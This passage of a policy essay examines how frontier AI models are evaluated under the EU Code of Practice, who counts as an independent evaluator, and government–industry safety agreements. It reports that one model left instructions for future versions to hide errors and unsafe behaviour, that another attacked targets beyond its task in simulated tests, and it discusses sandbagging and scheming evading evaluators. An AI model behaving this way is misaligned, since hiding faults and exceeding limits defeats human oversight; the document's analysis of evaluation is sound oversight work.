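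The duty to assess also produces a record. Without that duty, the company could sell the hacking model and never write down what its testers found. Even if the company's estimate turns out to be badly wrong, an investigator can compare it with what happened and look for the assumption that failed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice in managing risk.

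Incident reports could then improve the next tests. If criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network through a supplier's computer, a route the company never tested, the company can add that route to its practice network. Christoph points out that aviation and medicine already use incident databases this way, but finds that no system yet connects incidents across AI companies to the tests they run. For now, each company may learn from its own failures while its competitors keep using a test with the same gap.

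### The choices that stay with the provider

Even with better tests, the company would still choose the scenarios, the tiers, the safety margin, the level of risk it will accept and when to stop testing. Suppose the hacking model's true success rate against the well-defended network is 5%. A company that plans ten runs has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while one that plans a hundred has a chance of less than 1%. If neither saw a success, both could describe the result in the same words, although the Model Report should let the AI Office see how many runs each company did.

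Martino Lena cites OpenAI's published report on GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted the model's refusals in a test of its abilities as successes. Suppose the hacking model fails in 60 of its 100 runs and refuses in the other 40. If the company counts refusals as failures, the success rate is zero, and the highest true rate compatible with the results is 3.6%. If it leaves them out, the highest compatible rate rises to 6%. Under OpenAI's method, the success rate would be 40%. This cautious method avoids mistaking unwillingness for inability, but it may lead a company to restrict a model that could not have done the task.

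In her second example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment as a safeguard. Researchers could measure how much harder the monitoring had become, but more data could not settle whether the remaining risk was worth taking. That depends on how much weight one gives to the model's benefits and to the people who might be harmed.

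Martino Lena wants a public list of value judgements, which she calls a taxonomy. The AI Office would maintain the list, which could follow the Code's stages from identifying risks to monitoring after release. A company would find each of its decisions on the list and explain the principle behind it, but could still decide as it liked. The AI Office could then see, for example, that four companies count refusals as successes and a fifth counts them as failures, and ask the fifth to defend its choice.

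The proposal does not need to wait for agreement on what counts as safe. It would also improve on the present rules, which require a company to justify its tiers but leave it considerable freedom in what else it presents as a judgement. Companies might respond with standard phrases, as many do in privacy notices, and some explanations could help attackers if they became public. The AI Office could reduce the first problem by asking specific questions, such as how many runs the company planned before it began testing and how many it completed. It could address the second by publishing the questions and keeping the most sensitive answers confidential.

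## Who counts as an independent evaluator, and with what access

An outside evaluator can challenge the choices that the Code leaves to the provider. In the hacking example, the evaluator might give the model a network scanner that the provider's testers never tried, or object that the provider stopped after ten runs. But an evaluator that depends on the provider's goodwill has a reason to keep quiet, and one that can only send the model questions may miss the most important evidence.

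### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

The Code requires independent external evaluation in addition to the company's own tests, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. To use the second exception, the company must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, although the Code doesn't specify by how much.

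To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models, and good information security. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, so a company could search in good faith and still find no qualified evaluator. A company could also make its search fail by offering terms that a careful evaluator would refuse. The Code's requirement of adequate time, information and access is meant to prevent this.

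Evaluators often get much less time than they want. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often have 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power.

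The Code gives evaluators more protection after a model's release, when the public already has access to it. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure and do no deliberate harm. It also may not block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless publication would, for example, materially increase the systemic risk.

### An evaluator that the developer pays

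The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* expects evaluators to be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Managerial influence can come from shared owners, directors or staff. Financial influence comes from fees, shares or other business ties. A provider has operational influence when it controls how the evaluator works or what the evaluator reports.

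Suppose the hacking model's developer provides €2 million of an evaluator's €3 million annual income. If a harsh report ended the contract, most of the evaluator's staff could lose their jobs. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small enough to become this dependent. They cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also propose Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began after a boiler explosion in 1865, as an example for AI to follow. TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP shows that such bodies can fail too.

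An evaluator's other business with a developer may be worth more than the evaluation fee. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore damage Accenture's other business with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture would probably fail that condition, even if Faculty's staff are honest.

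Refusing fees removes only some of the pressure on an evaluator to please AI companies. METR gets access to the companies' unreleased models and free use of their products, but takes no other payment from them. It disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

### What happened when a pool paid the auditors

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with 473 of these factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the others to choose and pay their own auditors.

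The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives explain much of the change, rather than differences in the auditors' characters.

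The new system also led factories to reduce their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

AI developers could pay into a pool run by the AI Office. The Office would then randomly choose an evaluator from those qualified to test a given risk. If four were qualified to test for hacking, the one that tested a developer would have a one-in-four chance of being assigned that developer again, whatever the evaluator had reported. Another evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests.

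Several differences between Gujarat's pollution audits and AI evaluations make the size of the benefit hard to predict. An AI evaluation is harder to repeat than a chimney measurement because the second evaluator needs the same version of the model, the same tools and a comparable amount of computing power. Gujarat also had a legal limit for particulates, but no law sets a limit for a model's hacking skill, so a truthful report might not lead the company to change anything. And with only a handful of evaluators, there may be few to draw from at random.

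AI evaluators may also be more honest to begin with than Gujarat's auditors were, since many are nonprofits that publish their methods and depend on their reputation. Similar reforms would then improve their evaluations less. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show that a central pool would work without the repeat measurements. It does give a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators, and to check the evaluators' work.

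The AI Office has begun to hire some assessors itself. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory will develop hacking tests for the Office and carry out assessments on demand. Because the Office is the client, the developer doesn't control the fee. But a large consultancy may also earn money by helping customers install the models it assesses, so the Office would still have to check the firm's other business.

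### An evaluator staffed by former employees

An engineer who built the hacking model's filter might leave the company and join the organisation that tests it. She knows where the filter is weak, which could save the evaluator weeks. But she would also be judging her own work, and perhaps that of friends who are still at the company.

She may also own shares in the company. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former staff usually can't sell their shares for some time. If hers are worth €1 million and an honest but damaging report would reduce their value by 5%, she would lose €50,000 by writing it. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the relevant evaluation. This deals with the shares, but not with friendships or the hope of returning to a better-paid job at the company.

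Banning all former employees would exclude some of the few people who understand how these models are trained. A narrower rule could bar them from assessing anything they had worked on and require a waiting period before they joined any evaluation of their former employer. The AI Office has raised similar ideas for embedded evaluators, including cooling-off periods and rotating individual staff.

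### An evaluator whose report the developer may edit

Suppose an evaluator reports that the hacking model broke into the well-defended network in 3 of 100 runs, and names the unpatched software flaw it used. The company has good reason to remove the flaw's name from the report until hospitals have patched it. If the company also removes the three successes, readers might conclude that the model failed every time.

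Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. One of them said talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. A new firm that needs its first important client may be least able to refuse a requested change. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

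Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator may work for one developer this year and a competitor the next. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. A new training method, for instance, might be commercially valuable and also explain why a model hides its mistakes. If the company alone decides which details are confidential, it can weaken a report by removing supporting evidence, even if the conclusion stays the same.

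The AI Office might not see the missing details either. Under the Code, a company must include available reports by outside evaluators in its Model Report, but only as far as confidentiality obligations allow it to. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. A company's right to edit an evaluator's report is therefore acceptable only if it is limited to correcting errors and removing dangerous details, and if the evaluator keeps its conclusions and can tell readers where evidence is missing.

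### The AI Office's scoring system

Evaluators differ in skill and independence, and the AI Office wants a consistent way to compare them. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

According to the Commission's account of 21 October, the proposal received positive feedback, questions and concerns. Participants asked for the system and the criteria for financial and management independence to be clarified. The Office responded at the workshop and in a written report, but describes its answers as current views that may change as the field develops.

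How the Office combines the scores could matter as much as the criteria. Suppose it awarded up to ten points each for expertise and for financial, managerial and operational independence.

| Evaluator | Expertise | Financial | Managerial | Operational | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large consultancy with other business at the developer | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Small nonprofit that takes no fees from developers | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7.25 |

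Averaging the scores would rank the consultancy above the nonprofit, even though the consultancy depends heavily on the developer's money. Requiring at least five points on every criterion would exclude the consultancy and keep the nonprofit. Minimum scores would also shrink the pool of evaluators, so more companies could claim they had found nobody qualified.

The Office chose the participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some organisations that helped improve the system may later receive scores under it. As with the Code, the people who know the subject best have an interest in the result.

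The system is for evaluators that providers hire. The June invitation, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), excludes the Scientific Panel and the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. Panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one. The draft rules for the Commission's experts list shared ownership, governance, management, personnel, resources and contracts as factors in judging independence, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Under those factors, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would count against it.

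### What each level of access lets an evaluator find

Even a fully independent evaluator can report only what it can see. The table shows what more an evaluator could learn about the hacking model with different kinds of access.

| Access | What the evaluator could find | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through the public interface | Whether an ordinary customer can get help with an attack | What the model can do without its filters |
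| An unreleased version with few safeguards, including its written reasoning | How far the model gets on a practice network, and some signs that it is holding back | Deliberate failure that leaves no trace in the reasoning |
| Weights and internal signals | Whether the model internally recognises a test, or has a skill that further training can bring out | Why it learned to behave this way |
| Earlier versions, training data and reward records | Whether training rewarded the model for hiding failed attacks | How staff use the model inside the company |
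| Employee-like access to systems, documents and staff | Whether staff ignored warnings, and what the model did in internal use | Anything outside the agreed scope, or that staff are afraid to mention |

Evaluators usually work near the top of this table. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites research finding that developers typically only let outsiders send a model inputs and read its outputs. METR warned that its setup for testing OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (deliberate underperformance). The Institute concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. Even reading the reasoning might not have been enough, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

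Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. It argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that has learned to hide such aims could pass the final test, though an earlier version might have revealed them.

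OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who tested only the released model might not have learned of this. A developer can find and publish such a problem itself, as OpenAI did, but outsiders then have to trust it to do so every time.

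More access gives the developer more ways to watch the evaluator. A company that records test questions could train its model on them, which would spoil the next test. The Code therefore forbids signatories from storing or analysing an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. The draft rules for the Commission's own evaluations went further, letting the Commission require the same levels of access as the provider's employees and tell the provider to remove logging that could track the Commission's work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, now governs the technical means of access and the appointment of experts.

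### Embedded evaluation and the pledges of September 2026

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work with employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could watch the hacking model develop over months and ask an engineer why a worrying result disappeared from the final report.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to admit embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged the same kind of access on 12 September. Anthropic then named Faculty as an evaluator, but what Faculty's staff could see and how they would report were still unsettled. Anthropic also discussed pilot projects with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would avoid the problem of Anthropic paying its evaluators directly.

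OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms for Apollo show how far "employee-like" can fall short of an employee's access:

- **Access:** six researchers can examine selected models, training data, rewards and monitoring systems, within agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.
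- **Duration:** the team works inside OpenAI for four months.
- **Staff:** Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it may suggest names.
- **Publication:** Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions.

A further restriction is that Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers can then see that information is missing, but an engineer's account of an ignored warning could remain unpublished if no document supported it.

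Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote, according to CNBC, that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an evaluator who meets only employees chosen by the company would have trouble discovering such fear.

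The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The published terms support his argument, since they limit access to four months and conversations to approved colleagues, restrictions that few employees face. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which called only for an outside auditor or evaluator. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. The pilot could still be valuable because it covers unreleased models and training records that most outsiders never see.

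### Proposals for a common European rule

The AI Office is now asking what terms every developer should offer. It invited proposals for a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November. The call points to Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a GovAI white paper, and the minimum conditions in a public letter by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

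| | What the proposals agree on, as the Commission defines the approach | What the workshop will discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access to models, systems, staff and documents | Whether it should include training data, internal logs, incident records and advance notice of new training methods |
| Duration | An extended period | Continuous, fixed-term or periodic work |
| Publication | Not part of the definition | Which findings evaluators may publish, why and for how long a provider may delay them, and how to mark redactions |

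The Office also asks who should grade embedded evaluators and how to settle disputes over widening an investigation. If Faculty examined the hacking model and found signs that a newer, internal model was attacking systems outside its tests, a fixed scope would let the developer refuse further investigation. A right to extend the work would help most in such a case, but it would make the evaluation harder to plan and could expose more trade secrets.

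Hungary has proposed a more direct role for the EU, which Martino Lena describes as putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico, says the proposals include external evaluators in the developers' laboratories. The difference matters because an external evaluator may depend on a contract with the developer, which a public official doesn't have. A team that answered to the AI Office could also report its findings directly to the authority that can act on them.

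The Commission would have trouble putting such teams in place without the companies' agreement, because its power to enter business premises does not cover checks on the models themselves and most leading developers are American. The Office would also have to compete with these companies for staff, and officials who spent years working beside a developer's employees might come to share their assumptions. Rotating officials would help with the last problem, but the Office would lose people just as they came to understand the systems.

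### Audits required by state law in the United States

Kokotajlo told NPR that only laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be would change the balance of power. NPR reported that no such law existed. Illinois's bill SB 315 comes close by requiring annual audits from 2028. California has opted for a registry of auditors instead.

A legal duty to undergo audits covers developers that would rather not hire an auditor. It also gives auditors steady work and makes it illegal to refuse them access. But yearly audits are too infrequent to check every model before release. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within a few months in 2026. A company could pass its audit in January and train a model far better at hacking by June. The auditor could still check whether the company had a sound process for assessing new models.

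A registry can improve the quality of auditors by letting the public look them up and, if it has rules for removal, by excluding dishonest ones. By itself, it does not require developers to hire an auditor, and a simple list would not show whether an auditor earns most of its income from one client. A registry would work better combined with a hiring requirement. Developers would have to hire an auditor from the register, and the authority that keeps it could remove any auditor that concealed its findings. Developers would still choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment, unless the law also assigned those decisions to someone else.

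## Agreements between governments and developers outside EU law

The British and American institutes that test frontier models before release need the developers' consent to do so. Their agreements with developers grew out of public promises that began in 2023, two years before the Code of Practice.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises to President Biden in July 2023. The White House grouped them under safety, security and trust in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and promised to follow them with an executive order and legislation. The companies agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights and to publish what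 their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

The commitments did not appoint anyone to check whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) checked by scoring what each of the sixteen companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing would also have scored zero,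 so the low scores are weak evidence of poor security and better evidence that the public could not tell whether the companies had kept their commitments.

In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models. A smaller group of governments and developers also agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. They set no deadline for developers to hand over models and no consequences for failing to do so. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to early access.

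At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises that were easier to check, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that point, it would not develop or release the model. In 2025, METR found that twelve companies had published safety policies, fewer than the twenty signatories.

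Publishing a framework does not prove that a company follows it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information more than a month later. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. The commitments include transparency but set no deadline for each model, and no authority can rule on the dispute. The Code of Practice adopted the idea of frameworks and risk thresholds from the Seoul commitments and added deadlines.

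### How an institute tests a model under agreement

The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published a report on each.

Suppose the developer of the hacking model has a similar agreement. Days or weeks before launch, it gives the institute access to a nearly finished version, usually through an online interface and without handing over the weights. The developer may switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The institute runs its own tests and keeps many of them secret from the developer.

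The institute then tells the developer what it found. If the model broke into the well-defended network, the developer might strengthen its filters or delay the launch. The institute can publish a summary that leaves out trade secrets covered by the agreement and details that would help attackers. It does not certify the model as safe, and it cannot stop the release.

A government institute has two advantages over most private evaluators. The developer does not pay it, and its staff can draw on what the intelligence services know about real attackers. But an institute that relies on goodwill for access to the next model has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with the developer.

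Governments can sometimes restrict a model by other means. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ ζητά κοινή γραμμή με τις ΗΠΑ* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. Anthropic concluded that it would have to verify every user's nationality and turned both models off for all its customers. The order had nothing to do with a testing agreement, but a developer that knows its government can do this may find it harder to refuse a request for voluntary testing.

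### What the British tests found

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step cyberattack, which the model completed in 3 of 10 attempts. By the standard used earlier for runs without a success, the true success rate could be between about 7% and 65%. This uncertainty matters less than it would after ten failures, because one success is enough to show that the model can complete the simulated attack.

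The number of steps also affects how to read the result. If every step were equally hard and the model had only one try at each, the chance of finishing would be

chance of finishing = p^32,

where p is the chance of getting one step right. A 30% chance of finishing then requires a p of about 96%.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
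| 99% | 72% |

Real attacks are less regular, since some steps are harder than others and an attacker can often retry a failed step. But the way success rates compound across steps may explain why such results can change quickly. If a model's success rate at each step rises from 90% to 99%, it does only slightly better on short tasks but goes from nearly always failing the long task to usually completing it. Attackers can also repeat the whole attempt, and five independent attempts with a 30% success rate each give an 83% chance of at least one success.

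A simulation can overstate the danger to a real company, whose staff might notice the intruder and cut the connection. It may also understate the danger if criminals have better tools or more time.

The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the institute had tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside the limits of its task through a supplier's software, without being told to. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and the public version has filters that this one lacked, so the 29.2% figure does not predict how often a customer would see such behaviour. The comparison between the two models is more informative, because it suggests that the newer one was over four times as likely to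 exceed its instructions in this setting.

OpenAI had already begun releasing Astra when the result was published on 28 September. The company may have learned of it earlier, since institutes normally report to the developer first. Customers and other governments learned of it only when it was published.

### The network of institutes

An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The AI Office represents the EU in the network, which has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

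Its main work is to find common testing methods. If the British institute gives a model two hours per hacking attempt and the Japanese institute gives it ten minutes, they may report very different success rates for the same model. A minister who saw only the Japanese figure might think the model harmless. Common methods would also spare developers from preparing for ten different tests, which may make them more willing to take part.

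The members' first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make up facts when summarising a text. Small differences in method, and in how each institute ran the model, affected the results. Agreement will probably be harder to reach on long hacking tests than on these short questions, because long tests involve more choices about tools, time and scoring. Later exercises covered safeguards in ten languages and the testing of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

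The network can recommend a method but cannot require a developer to submit a model, and membership does not guarantee access. A Kenyan institute that follows the agreed method still needs OpenAI or Anthropic to give it access to their models, and a developer with limited staff may prefer to work with the governments of its largest markets.

### The Commission's own attempts

The European Commission has also tried to reach agreements. In April 2024 the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for senior EU and US officials, set up a dialogue between the AI Office and the US institute. The two bodies were to exchange scientific information on tests, risks and technical trends, building on a joint plan for evaluation tools from December 2022. Talks that July covered the labelling of AI-generated content, public computing infrastructure and socially useful applications. The dialogue helped each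 side learn what the other was doing, but it placed no obligations on developers, and neither side agreed to accept the other's test results.

InfoCom reports that at a lunch with G7 leaders and company heads in France in June 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for the G7 countries to share information and for independent bodies to evaluate models before release. She compared this with testing aircraft before they fly. The comparison goes further than EU law, which does not require frontier models to be certified before release in the way that airliners must be certified before carrying passengers.

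In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen said she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). The heads of several American companies had already called for slower development. Von der Leyen also named Canada and the UK as partners for work on model evaluation, verification and security. It is unclear whether the companies accepted or whether the meeting took place.

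Six days later the Commission joined the leaders and ministers of 21 countries in a call for tighter control of frontier models. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and Spain. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, describes it, they made three demands:

- Companies should test models before release as a matter of obligation, and qualified outside experts should assess them with enough access to judge the risks.
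- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models pass agreed levels of capability.

The first demand is stricter than the AI Act, which lets a provider's own staff do the testing. The Commission was therefore asking for a worldwide rule that EU law did not yet contain.

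The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the signatories could not impose the rule where companies train their models. They could still require testing before models are sold in their markets. That would put real pressure on developers if the EU and the other signatories acted together, although a developer might respond by releasing its best models in those markets later or not at all.

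### The White House accord

A week after that call, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

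*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control in the one-page text. First, the company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and has problems fixed.

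This division of work resembles the one in the Code's Commitment 8, so the list of signatories is surprising. Meta refused the Code but signed the accord, while Microsoft did the opposite. The accord is much less specific, which may explain Meta's choice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards themselves.

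The accord also gives the auditor a narrow task, which is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If the hacking model's developer intended its filter to block half of all dangerous requests, and the filter does so, the auditor could truthfully give it a good report. The accord leaves it to the company to decide whether blocking half is enough.

The administration announced no means of enforcing the commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called them "morally binding" and said such complex models were hard for outsiders to examine. He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers and would be an obvious agency to pursue a company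 that falsely claimed to comply.

The White House supplied some dates on 3 December, after members of its AI task force met the six companies. CNA (2026) lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** the companies form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** they have minimum standards for those controls, and each aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

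A company that started looking for an auditor on the day of the announcement would have had about nineteen working days, slightly less than is appropriate under the Code for the public call alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had a head start because both had already named embedded evaluators. Outsiders can use the dates to see which companies are late, but they can more easily confirm that a company has hired an auditor than that it has given the auditor enough access. A company could meet every deadline while letting its auditor see very little.

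The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days for its work, which would end around 12 February 2027. At its first official meeting, it agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. The report could become the basis for firmer rules, since the accord allows that it may one day make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump has so far opposed such legislation, and Congress has not agreed on any.

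### The Paris call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants in Paris and online, including several who had stayed out of the September call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK, as well as the US Treasury secretary. Seven companies took part, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. ABC Color's list does not include the Commission.

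The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety. Governments, developers and researchers committed to creating a common framework for evaluating models, using the work of the network of institutes. The evaluations would cover hacking, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse. Participants would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

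The repository could be the most useful part. Someone who wants to compare the hacking skills of two models has to find two reports and work out whether the testers used the same tools and the same number of attempts. A standard format would put those details side by side. The repository's usefulness depends heavily on who decides what is sensitive, because a developer could use the exception for sensitive information to withhold embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones.

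The developers also promised to inform the public about known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate their models and provide ways to shut them down. Governments plan to set up secure channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Whistleblower channels matter because evaluators often meet only staff chosen by the company. An engineer who saw colleagues ignore a warning about the hacking model could use such a channel to report it.

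Macron wrote afterwards that "we secured commitments from everyone" (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). But the French presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor penalties, as Libnanews (2026) points out. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the UK institute's expertise and wants to raise the subject at the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The call remains open to new signatories.

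### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Signatories | Content | Deadlines | Verification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 companies | Testing before release, protection of weights, public reporting | None for most promises | None built in; researchers scored public disclosures | None |
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | A group of governments and developers | Government testing before and after release | None | None | None |
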